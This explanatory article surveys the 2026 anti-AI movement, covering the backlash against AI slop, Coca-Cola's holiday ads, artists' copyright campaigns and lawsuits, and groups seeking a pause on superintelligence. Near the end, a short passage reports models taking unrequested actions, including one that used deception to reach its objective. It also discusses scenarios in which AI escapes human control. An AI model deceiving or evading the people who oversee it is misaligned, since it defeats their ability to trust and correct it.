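# The anti-AI movement in 2026: from social media backlash to organised politics

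## How online complaints about AI turned into campaigns

The anti-AI movement is a set of campaigns, with no common leader or programme, that oppose some or all uses of artificial intelligence. Some members are illustrators, writers and musicians who want AI companies to ask before copying their work, and to pay for it. Others live near planned data centres, have stopped using chatbots on principle, or fear that the most capable systems will escape human control. Many want limits or payment rather than abolition. In 2026 they marched, lobbied, signed petitions and spoke at planning meetings, and news outlets began to write about them as one movement.

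The campaigns' slogans are often vague about what "AI" covers. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) finds the same vagueness in legislation, where one text regulates an "AI system" and another "AI technologies" in general. Most of the complaints concern generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A user types a request and the program composes an answer piece by piece rather than retrieving a finished one, though the result can be very close to something it learned from.

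Training data are the text, images and recordings an AI model learns from. In training, a computer predicts a missing piece, such as the next word of a sentence, compares its prediction with the original, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers to make the next prediction closer. Companies gathered much of this material from the public web, usually without asking the people who made it.

AI is trained and run in data centres, buildings full of computers that also run other online services. They use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Construction is moving fast, and Goldman (2026) put big tech's spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion (*Big tech will spend nearly 700 billion on AI this year*). As a result, a technology that most people encounter on a screen now also has a physical presence near some people's homes.

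### AI slop and the Coca-Cola advertisements

The most popular online complaint about generative AI is "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content published in bulk. People also mock this content with the hashtag #AISlop. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces "slop" to around 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime; it later came to mean animal feed and refuse. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture that they found lazy and all alike. They began using it for AI pictures after image generators that work from typed descriptions became widely available in 2022. Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense in June 2025, and Merriam-Webster made "slop" its 2025 word of the year.

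Nobody has precisely defined AI slop. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, 2026) lists three typical features: it looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and it is mass-produced. The paper also defends slop, up to a point, because people collectively want more content than humans can supply.

Li and Banks read 516 posts and comments that mention "AI slop" in six Reddit communities, dating from January 2023 to October 2025. The most common complaints were about visible mistakes, such as animals with human bodies, blended faces, and an exit sign that reads "expror". Posters also objected to videos of cruelty to kittens and puppies, incoherent plots, and invented facts such as the deaths of living celebrities. They blamed platforms for pushing this content at them. But some posters enjoyed it, and some defended well-made AI work as different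 from slop. Li and Banks therefore define slop as AI content that its audience contests, which means that examining a picture alone can't settle whether it is slop.

Publishers object to inaccurate AI-generated books. In *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop* (Birchall, 2026), Dan Conway, head of the British trade body the Publishers Association, says dozens of AI-generated biographies appear on Amazon as soon as a Premier League club signs a major player. He worries more about the same kind of inaccuracies in medical and educational books.

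Coca-Cola's Christmas advertising shows how hard it is to measure this kind of anger. The company released three AI-made commercials in November 2024 and another AI film in 2025. ContentGrip's *Coca-Cola’s AI holiday ad sparks backlash again* reported that about 100 people worked on the second campaign, including five AI specialists who generated and refined more than 70,000 clips. Critics still called it slop. A student newspaper at Seton Hall University noted that the truck seemed to gain and lose wheels from shot to shot, and estimated 10,000 likes against 160,000 dislikes.

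Firms that track social media reported conflicting public reactions to Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas campaign. Creative Bloq's *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad* cited a figure of 61% positive sentiment. ContentGrip cited data from CARMA showing that positive reactions fell from 23.8% before the launch to 10.2% after it, while negative ones barely changed, from 31.4% to 32%. Marketing-Interactive reported that 93.8% of discussions were neutral. The firms presumably collected different posts and classified them by different rules, which is a reason to distrust any single "sentiment" percentage about AI.

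Viewers in advertising tests liked the films. MediaPost reported that the ad-testing company System1 showed the 2024 commercial to a panel without saying that AI had made it, and it scored 5.9, the highest possible rating. The 2025 film got the same score. System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* mentions a few negative comments about AI, but reports that a large majority saw the film as a charming cartoon about animals. System1 sells these tests to advertisers, so it has some interest in finding that its panel is more reliable than online reactions. Still, the panel is better evidence of what ordinary viewers think than online comments, which come only from people who chose to comment.

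Coca-Cola still changed course. Its 2026 holiday films, titled "Enjoy Joy", show families and friends at seasonal activities. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) presents the change as a turn away from the work that drew the backlash. If that is right, a vocal minority led a very large company to change its advertising, even though the company's own audience had few complaints.

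By then other brands were using the absence of AI as a selling point. In 2025 Creative Bloq had quoted a critic on X who predicted that companies would go out of their way to show that real people made their advertisements. In November 2026 Levi's released a holiday film in clay animation, and Karlovitch (2026), in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*, contrasted it with the glut of machine-made work. Levi's also had reason to try something new because its previous campaign had not brought in the expected customers. Creative Bloq's *Prada's hand-drawn holiday campaign is an utter joy* presented the fashion house's drawings as a lesson for Coca-Cola. Other anti-slop work is cheaper and funnier. In March 2026 the programmer Mihir Maroju launched Your AI Slop Bores Me, a website where strangers play the chatbot by answering one another's questions and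 drawing pictures on request. It reached 50 million hits within the month.

### The June 2026 report

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* described a scattered backlash on TikTok, Instagram and X that was "consolidating into organised online campaigns with growing political reach". It named the hashtags #AntiAI, #AISlop and #StopAI, and said that videos critical of AI regularly attract millions of views.

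In a video with more than 300,000 views from a channel called Inside AI, a humanoid robot taking part in a role-play "shoots" a person with a fake gun, without recognising that the gun is harmless. A TikTok compilation with more than 2.2 million likes covered people who used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of others without their consent.

IBTimes UK then named three campaigns:

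- Pull the Plug, a British grassroots group that wants tighter oversight of AI. The outlet linked both videos to it.
- Stealing Isn't Innovation, in which around 800 writers, artists and musicians, including members of the band R.E.M., object to unlicensed training on their work.
- ControlAI, which lobbies for safeguards on the most advanced systems and says that more than 100 UK parliamentarians from several parties support it. One of them is Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

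According to IBTimes UK, the three are connected by "momentum turning into political pressure" rather than by ideology. That claim rests on figures that measure very different things. A view records that a clip played on someone's screen. The viewer may have been alarmed, amused or not paying attention, and may have seen the clip because a recommendation system favours alarming ones. A like takes one tap. Neither shows whether the person would give money, attend an event or vote differently, and IBTimes UK offered no evidence that Pull the Plug made either video or gained a member from it. The 800 signatures and the 100 parliamentarians are much smaller figures but much better evidence, because they represent identifiable people who took a position in public.

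Posts against AI can also collect likes for businesses that have no opinion on it. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* describes hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" that post AI-generated images against data centres. A typical image shows a message of defiance that a farmer has supposedly mowed into farmland, and the same farmer and message appear in state after state. Many collected thousands of likes. The reporter could not identify the owners, but the pages follow a familiar scheme in which spammers earn money from advertising and links. Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a nonprofit that works with local officials, took the spam as a sign of how uncontroversial the opposition has become, because content farms pick subjects that please nearly everyone. That seems a fair inference about the mood, but the likes are no use for counting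 supporters.

Online talk can lead people to organise protests over false claims as well as true ones. *The Rise of Anti-AI AI Slop*, in The Atlantic, describes how residents of a Long Island town planned a protest against a data-centre project after an inaccurate AI-generated search summary spread among them. The town supervisor had to debunk the rumour. The flyer for the protest also appeared to be AI-generated.

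### Which came first

Organised opposition to particular uses of AI is older than ChatGPT, so IBTimes UK's account, in which the hashtags came first and the organisations followed, does not fit the dates. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a collection of such disputes, includes the case of the Google employees who learned in March 2018 that their company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 signed a petition, several resigned, and in June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse. In 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most capable systems, was founded the same year. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, mobilised against a local project in early 2024.

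Social media was not needed to organise every protest. In June 2025 a Belgian trade union, backed by more than 20 others, organised a protest by animators at the Annecy animation festival in France, according to the *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. A PauseAI protest that summer drew about 60 people. A writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, judged in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the resistance so far was "disparate and localized" and had yet to join up as the climate movement once did.

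Pull the Plug is the campaign that least fits the account of hashtags growing into organisations. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who already had experience of building a protest movement as a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They set it up at the end of 2025, though IBTimes UK placed its "real presence" in what circulates on the platforms rather than in any formal structure. On 28 February 2026, Pull the Plug joined PauseAI in a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people attended at the peak, and the organisers counted 500 over the day, which made it the biggest AI protest in Britain up to then.

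Some campaigns grew out of online communities, and artists were attacking image generators online in 2022, before PauseAI existed. Computer Weekly's *AI enters its grassroots backlash era* describes fan-fiction writers who coordinate against platforms hosting copies of their stories that were harvested without permission.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the movement online, covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, from the release of ChatGPT to mid-June 2026. In 21 of these communities, people gather to attack AI, defend it or argue about it; the other four host general discussion. Excluding deleted and near-empty posts, the monthly total in the 21 rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. Product news could increase posting. Volume jumped by 141% around March 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator and users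 shared large numbers of images imitating the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

Zhang and colleagues found only 3,312 posts, about one in 280, that propose, share or seriously discuss doing something against AI. Many concern software, such as tools that disguise drawings to protect them from AI training or that try to detect AI-written essays. Fifteen of the posts mention QuitGPT (a boycott of ChatGPT), six mention a petition on Change.org, and two mention PauseAI. The researchers' list of boycotts and legal actions does not include Pull the Plug, ControlAI or Stealing Isn't Innovation.

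That evidence is weaker than it looks. The search began from a list of 46 known tools and actions, which may not have included those three names. When the researchers checked a sample of the posts the search had passed over, they estimated that it missed nearly all actions described without naming a tool. It would probably have missed a post that said only "come to the march on Saturday". The main count also left out comments, and posts on Reddit may not reflect what people post on TikTok.

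Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to label the posts. It classed 30.0% of those in the 21 communities as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. But people who posted about actions were less likely to post abuse than others in the same community, which suggests that the organisers and the angriest posters are, at least in part, different people.

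Social media did not start most of the campaigns whose origins are known, but it publicised them and gave them a vocabulary. It is less clear whether it also recruited people to them. Attendance at London protests rose from a few dozen in the summer of 2025 to about 300 eight months later, and Transformer's reporter met marchers who had not followed that week's biggest AI news, which suggests that the march drew people from well outside the usual circles. They may have heard about it on TikTok, or equally through climate groups and artists' networks, since the environmental charity Global Action Plan supported the march and picture-book illustrators came together as a group.

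### Timeline of 2026

The entries up to March draw mainly on the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a log whose compilers side with opponents of AI.

- January: about 15,000 nurses in New York begin a strike in which AI is one of the issues.
- By February: QuitGPT launches its boycott of ChatGPT.
- 28 February: Pull the Plug and PauseAI march in London.
- By March: the UK government retreats from a plan to ease AI training on copyrighted work.
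- March: Chow and Booth (2026), in *The People vs. AI*, report on nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists who gathered in Virginia over AI and data centres.
- 25 May: the investor Kevin O'Leary alleges a coordinated online attack on his Utah data-centre project, for which he blames China.
- June: IBTimes UK reports that online backlash is turning into organised campaigns.
- August: Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) describes a global movement, with data-centre protests as its loudest part.
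- 3 November: the United States holds the midterm elections that the Virginia activists had hoped to influence.
- 19 November: the trade press reports Coca-Cola's move away from AI-generated holiday films.
- 2 December: Crawford (2026), in *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays*, links both companies' seasonal campaigns to growing "AI fatigue".

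## Artists who want consent and payment before their work trains AI

The writers, musicians and actors behind Stealing Isn't Innovation accuse AI companies of theft. They say the companies copied their work without asking and used it to build products that compete with them. An illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator may have supplied, without pay, some of the pictures that made it good enough to replace her. In Global Voices (2026), Erin Madeley, who heads the Australian media and arts union MEAA, describes a business model of taking others' work "and selling it as their own".

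Copyright gives the author of a drawing, song or article the right to decide who may copy it, subject to exceptions that differ between countries. Copying a work, unlike stealing a painting, leaves the owner with the original, but the artists say they have lost control over the work and the money they could have charged for its use. Whether the companies broke the law depends mostly on whether training falls under one of the exceptions.

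### Where the copying happens

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a fox on her portfolio site.

1. A crawler, which is a program that follows links from page to page, reaches the site and downloads the drawing with its caption. That makes a first copy, on the disks of an AI developer or of an organisation that collects data for others.
2. Engineers filter the collection. They throw out duplicates and tiny files, resize the rest and store each picture next to its caption, which makes more copies.
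3. In training, a computer loads the fox into memory, typically adds random noise to it, and has the model predict that noise.
4. The finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can open it and find the fox. But models can sometimes reproduce pictures or texts almost exactly, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data. Engineers call this memorisation.
5. A user asks for a fox in the style of a children's book. The result may be close to the original drawing or may share only its style, which copyright does not protect.

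AI companies rarely dispute the copying in the first three steps, but they argue that it doesn't need permission and that the finished model is not itself a copy.

AI companies get some works without using a crawler. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. The legal-research company Ross Intelligence hired a contractor whose staff wrote training examples from a competitor's text. A fan or a publisher may also post the fox on another site, where the illustrator has no control over crawlers.

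### What Stealing Isn't Innovation asks for

The campaign began on 22 January 2026. *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future* (Sato, 2026) describes its organiser, the Human Artistry Campaign, as a group of organisations that includes the Recording Industry Association of America (the record labels' trade body), the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and unions of professional athletes. The roughly 800 signatories include the novelists George Saunders and Jodi Picoult and the actors Cate Blanchett and Scarlett Johansson. The organisers planned full-page advertisements in news outlets and social media posts.

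Sato lists the demands as licensing agreements, "a healthy enforcement environment" and a right for artists to opt out of training. The New York musicians' union Local 802 AFM says a licence would specify how a company may use a work, require the company to pay the creator for those uses and prohibit all others. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reports that the declaration asks the whole AI sector to follow the firms that already license some of their material. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) says the campaign cites those licensing deals as proof that a market exists.

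These artists would sell to AI companies at the right price, and abolishing AI isn't one of their demands. Part of the press release appeals to national ambition, warning that low-quality AI output endangers "America's AI superiority", partly through model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on other models' output.

Artists most likely ask for both licensing and an opt-out because many of them don't own the rights to their work. If companies need a licence to use a drawing, an illustrator who owns the rights can refuse by not granting one. But a singer's label may own her recordings, and an opt-out would let her refuse even when the label wants to license them.

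### Appeals in France and Australia

French authors have focused on how hard it is to prove that an AI company used their work. In *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative*, which the authors' rights society La Scam circulated on 27 April 2026, writers, journalists, composers, photographers and others say that AI systems absorb their works without consent or payment. They say they can't prove it because a single novel is impossible to find among billions of items when the company won't disclose what it used. They asked the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, to pass a bill that would require an AI company to show it had not used a work if there were serious signs that it had.

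Animators have directed their demands at their own industry. On 12 June, Les Intervales, an association that fights abuse and discrimination, published an online appeal asking the Annecy animation festival and its organiser, Citia, to take a position on generative AI (Choppin, 2026, *Festival d'Annecy 2026*). Although a festival can't change copyright law, it can decide which films to show. Animators had protested at the same festival a year earlier.

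In Australia, the union MEAA runs a campaign called Stop AI Theft. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, it asked for a right to opt out of training, a law that forces companies to pay for work they have already used, and public disclosure of training data. In an open letter to the heads of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, it demands payment for past as well as future use. Global Voices also reports complaints that a training licence would not fix. Voice actors say companies cloned their voices, and Indigenous activists object to people who sell AI-generated fakes of Indigenous art. Copyright does not cover a voice or an artistic tradition, so protecting them would require other laws.

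Songwriters and publishers joined in. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) reports that an open letter led by the music-rights organisation APRA AMCOS had more than 7,000 signatures by July 2026, and that its supporters went to Parliament House to meet the arts minister. Another campaign, Not AI’s to Take, had collected 13,530 signatures on a petition to keep existing protections.

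### Who would receive the money

Licence fees go to whoever owns the rights, which in music is often a label. Major labels sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in 2024 and later made licensing deals with them. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents musicians in the United States and Canada and is the parent union of Local 802, then sued Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records. The union says on *Human Made Human Paid* that these labels licensed their catalogues to Suno and Udio and paid nothing to the musicians who played on the recordings, in breach of the union's contract.

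Local 802 promotes the Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign, which the record labels' trade body helps to run. The two agree that AI companies should pay, but they are on opposite sides of a lawsuit over who should get the money.

The AFM also wants its next contract with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records to require consent, credit and payment for musicians when AI companies use their work for training or for generating music. The contract covers all major-label recordings in the two countries. Talks were due to resume on 3 November 2026. The union says it isn't fighting the technology itself.

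Hollywood unions had already won AI clauses after their strikes in 2023, though these mostly concern how studios use AI. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material they're given was AI-generated. Actors won consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves. The writers' contract doesn't ban training AI on their scripts, but it reserves the union's right to argue that such training is illegal.

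### One drawing under four rules

Under an opt-in rule, a developer may train on a work only if its owner agrees, while an opt-out rule allows training unless the owner objects. The United States has neither rule and instead has fair use, a general defence that lets people copy without permission when a court considers the use fair. The European Union has had an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) since 2019, and it includes an opt-out.

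| Rule | If the illustrator does nothing | If she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The developer must leave the fox out. | Nothing changes, because she never had to object. |
| Opt-out | The developer may use the fox and owes her nothing. | The developer must leave the fox out of future training. |
| US fair use | The developer may use the fox if a court would find the use fair. | Her objection doesn't settle the matter. She can sue. |
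| EU exception | The developer may copy the fox if it has lawful access to it. | A company must leave it out if she objected in a form that software can read. Research organisations may still copy it. |

Under fair use, a judge weighs four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. A developer would argue that its use is transformative because its model can draw far more than foxes in scarves. The second is the nature of the work, which favours the illustrator because a drawing is creative rather than factual. The third is how much of the work the developer copied, which here is all of it, though courts sometimes accept that. The fourth is how the copying affects the market for the work. Neither the illustrator nor the developer can know the outcome before she sues.

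An artist in Europe can opt out by adding a notice to her site that tells crawlers not to mine it. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to adopt a policy for respecting such notices and publish a summary of their training data. But the artist has to know about the notice, and it may not protect copies of her work on other people's sites. It also can't remove her work from a model already trained on it. Opting out therefore gives artists limited consent and no payment, which is why most of the campaigns want more.

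### What the companies reply

AI companies compare training to study. A student who looks at ten thousand drawings learns how foxes look and how illustrators draw fur, and owes nobody a fee. Companies argue that a model likewise learns patterns and turns its material into something new, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

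The comparison between AI training and a student's learning works better for the finished model than for the steps before it, because a student doesn't need to store ten thousand files first. In court, AI companies therefore rely on the argument that the copying was fair because of its purpose, which is a more modest claim than "learning is not copying".

Their other main argument is scale. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes a court filing in which Anthropic says it trained Claude on song lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items. Negotiating with each owner would be hopeless, since many web pages don't name one. The total price could also be unaffordable. At $3,000 per item, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay per book in a settlement over pirated copies, a billion items would cost $3 trillion.

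That calculation assumes individual deals at a price set by a lawsuit. Collecting societies already license songs in bulk to radio stations, and one contract with a large label covers its whole catalogue. Sato notes that labels and news publishers have signed such deals, including Vox Media, which owns the outlet that published her report. These deals show that licensing is practical for owners of large catalogues, but it may not work for the fox's illustrator, because no company has much reason to negotiate with one illustrator and she may have no collecting society to represent her.

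### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had not produced evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. A May 2025 report from the US Copyright Office had similarly concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

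The judges disagreed about the claim that matters most to artists, that the model competes with them. Alsup compared the claim to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model can flood a market in a way schoolchildren can't. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases if the authors brought proof. Meta won, but later plaintiffs could learn from his reasoning what evidence to collect.

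Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claim, that it had pirated about half a million books. Alsup had already found the training lawful, so a company that bought and scanned its books would not have faced the same claim. The sum is therefore a benchmark for piracy, although *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. Mills dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

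The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the owner of the copied text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from decisions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded by relevance, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

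Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. The judges replied that training was only a step towards a product with the same purpose as Westlaw. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*. They also wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), they noted that Ross could have written its own questions from the ten million free court decisions it had.

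This ruling helps artists on one point, since a company can't make copying fair merely by putting a model between the copy and the product. But Ross had built a direct rival to the source it copied, priced it to match and advertised the comparison. An image generator threatens picture-book illustration in general rather than one particular picture of a fox, and Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether that kind of harm counts. Ross's system also generated no new text. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

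Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That would be a huge victory for the campaigns, but Montgomery-Reeves states a much narrower holding, about a would-be competitor that used the material for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in generative AI cases.

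Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, and there may be few accurate ways to summarise a point of law.

A case about song lyrics is closer to the artists' complaint. Music publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic answers that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear.

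At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing that month, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In November a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

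European courts have split on whether an AI model contains copies of the work it was trained on. In November 2025 the English High Court ruled against the picture agency Getty Images, finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures it learned from. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs, because simple prompts reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. It also ruled that the European text and data mining exception did not cover that kind of memorisation. The results differ partly because the evidence did, so an illustrator's case may depend a good deal on whether she can get a model to reproduce her work.

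Williams (2026) noted in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* on 5 November that none of this settles the matter in the United States. A week earlier, the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief against OpenAI in another large group of cases. The biggest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit, and Anthropic agreed to it in 2025, before the Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign existed. The licensing deals the campaign praises also began before it launched. The campaign has publicised the artists' case, but no US ruling, settlement or law can clearly be credited to it.

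### What governments have done

Creators had their clearest win in Australia. The government considered a copyright exception that would have let AI companies mine local work without permission. After creators and media companies objected, the government ruled out the exception in October 2025 and repeated that promise in its National AI Plan that December. Stop AI Theft claims this as a success. The timing supports the claim, but large media businesses were lobbying for the same thing, so it is hard to judge how much the union contributed.

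The decision preserved an opt-in rule but brought artists no money. Copyright law is also national, so Australian law has little power over copying in an American data centre. AdNews reports that the open letter of July 2026 responded to allegations that companies had trained AI on Australian songs anyway. Not AI's to Take warns that later decisions could still weaken the existing protections.

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception that would let AI developers train on works unless the rights holders opted out, but it had retreated from the plan by March 2026. The existing law therefore still applies, and it allows people to mine works without permission only for non-commercial research. Like Australia's law, it is hard to use against training that may have happened abroad. Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence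 that the training had happened in Britain. Artists probably contributed to the government's retreat, since they were the plan's most visible opponents, but they have not obtained the disclosure rule that would help them sue. We Are Better Than This, a campaign by five children's book illustrators, has been collecting signatures on a petition for one. Parliament considers petitions for debate once they reach 100,000 signatures.

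The EU has kept its 2019 exception and the accompanying opt-out. French authors sought stronger protection through a national bill from senator Laure Darcos. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes the bill's single article, under which a court in a civil dispute would presume that an AI company had used a protected work if any sign in the system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence. If a chatbot produced something very close to an illustrator's drawing of a fox, she would no longer have to find the drawing in a dataset she can't see.

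The bill deals with how to prove that a work was used and does not settle whether the use was legal. A company that failed to rebut the presumption could probably still argue that the European exception covered its copying, unless the illustrator had opted out.

Opponents say the bill demands the impossible. *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that companies can't prove they didn't use a work, and that the bill would lead to more lawsuits and handicap French AI. The objection has some merit, since a developer with poor records might struggle to show that its data never included a particular drawing. But only the developer can search that data, so the burden is lighter for the company than for the illustrator. Technology firms also warned that some AI models could leave France, though Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that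 they named none.

The French AI company Mistral lobbied against the bill alongside Afnum, a trade body for the digital industry, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected on grounds of technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, and said he would prefer a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. A tax could pay artists without anyone having to trace each work, but it would not let artists refuse to have their work used for training.

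The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. The authors' appeal of 27 April came after that vote and was aimed at the Assemblée, where the bill reached the agenda but was not debated. The Socialist group had scheduled it for 19 November, a day when the group could set the agenda. Two days beforehand the bill had slipped to seventh place, and Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*, reported confusion over a compromise amendment that might have allowed the debate to go ahead. The authors had warned in April that even one amendment would kill the bill, because a changed text has to go back to the Senate. The deputies ran out of time before they reached it.

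## Campaigners who want the most powerful AI stopped or slowed

While artists object to something AI companies have already done, ControlAI, PauseAI and a smaller American group called Stop AI object mainly to the companies' efforts to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The three groups want governments to prevent this, at least until somebody knows how to control such a system. Pull the Plug marches with PauseAI but worries more about the AI that people already use.

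### The argument for waiting

Campaigners put the case in different ways, but most versions run roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to guarantee that people could control it.
3. If people lost control of it, it could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and they might be unable to switch it off.
4. Competition makes it hard for any one company to stop alone.
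5. Governments should therefore ban or pause the work until someone can show that it is safe.

Some of the best-known support for the third premise comes from AI developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. PauseAI (2026) says that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in principle.

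The warnings became more specific in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction above 10%. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) gives the period as "within a decade", while Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) gives it as "by the end of the decade", which is much sooner. Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could soon wipe out humanity.

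Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a standard AI textbook, told PauseAI that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a lower median, 5%, for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, though the question did not assume that anyone would build superintelligence. These percentages are personal judgements, because nobody has an accepted way to calculate them. But the argument does not depend on a precise figure, since few people would board a plane with even a 5% chance of crashing.

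The second premise has the most direct evidence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* refers to disclosures by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute about models that took increasingly sophisticated actions nobody had asked for, including one that used deception to reach its objective. Such behaviour suggests developers can't fully control today's models, but it doesn't show that a model could seize power, so the third premise still depends on a forecast about much stronger systems.

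### Objections and replies

Sceptics suspect that the warnings are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors. That may explain some of what chief executives say. It is a poor explanation for the warnings from Coxon, who gave up his job, and Russell, who works at a university, though both could still be wrong.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). In *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, even by its sponsors' account. Others say the law can't sensibly ban something that doesn't exist.

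A British bill drafted by ControlAI defines superintelligence as systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace, evade or disable the human authorities in charge. That is a clearer target than "intelligence", but nobody can test a system for this ability before building it. The bill therefore restricts precursors as well, but these are also hard to define, because a broad definition could include models that people use now.

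If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also delay those cures. ControlAI replies that it supports specialised AI for science and medicine. But one general-purpose model can write software, help a biologist and perhaps help design its successor, so a ban aimed at the last use might also deprive people of the other two. How much they would lose depends on where lawmakers set the limit.

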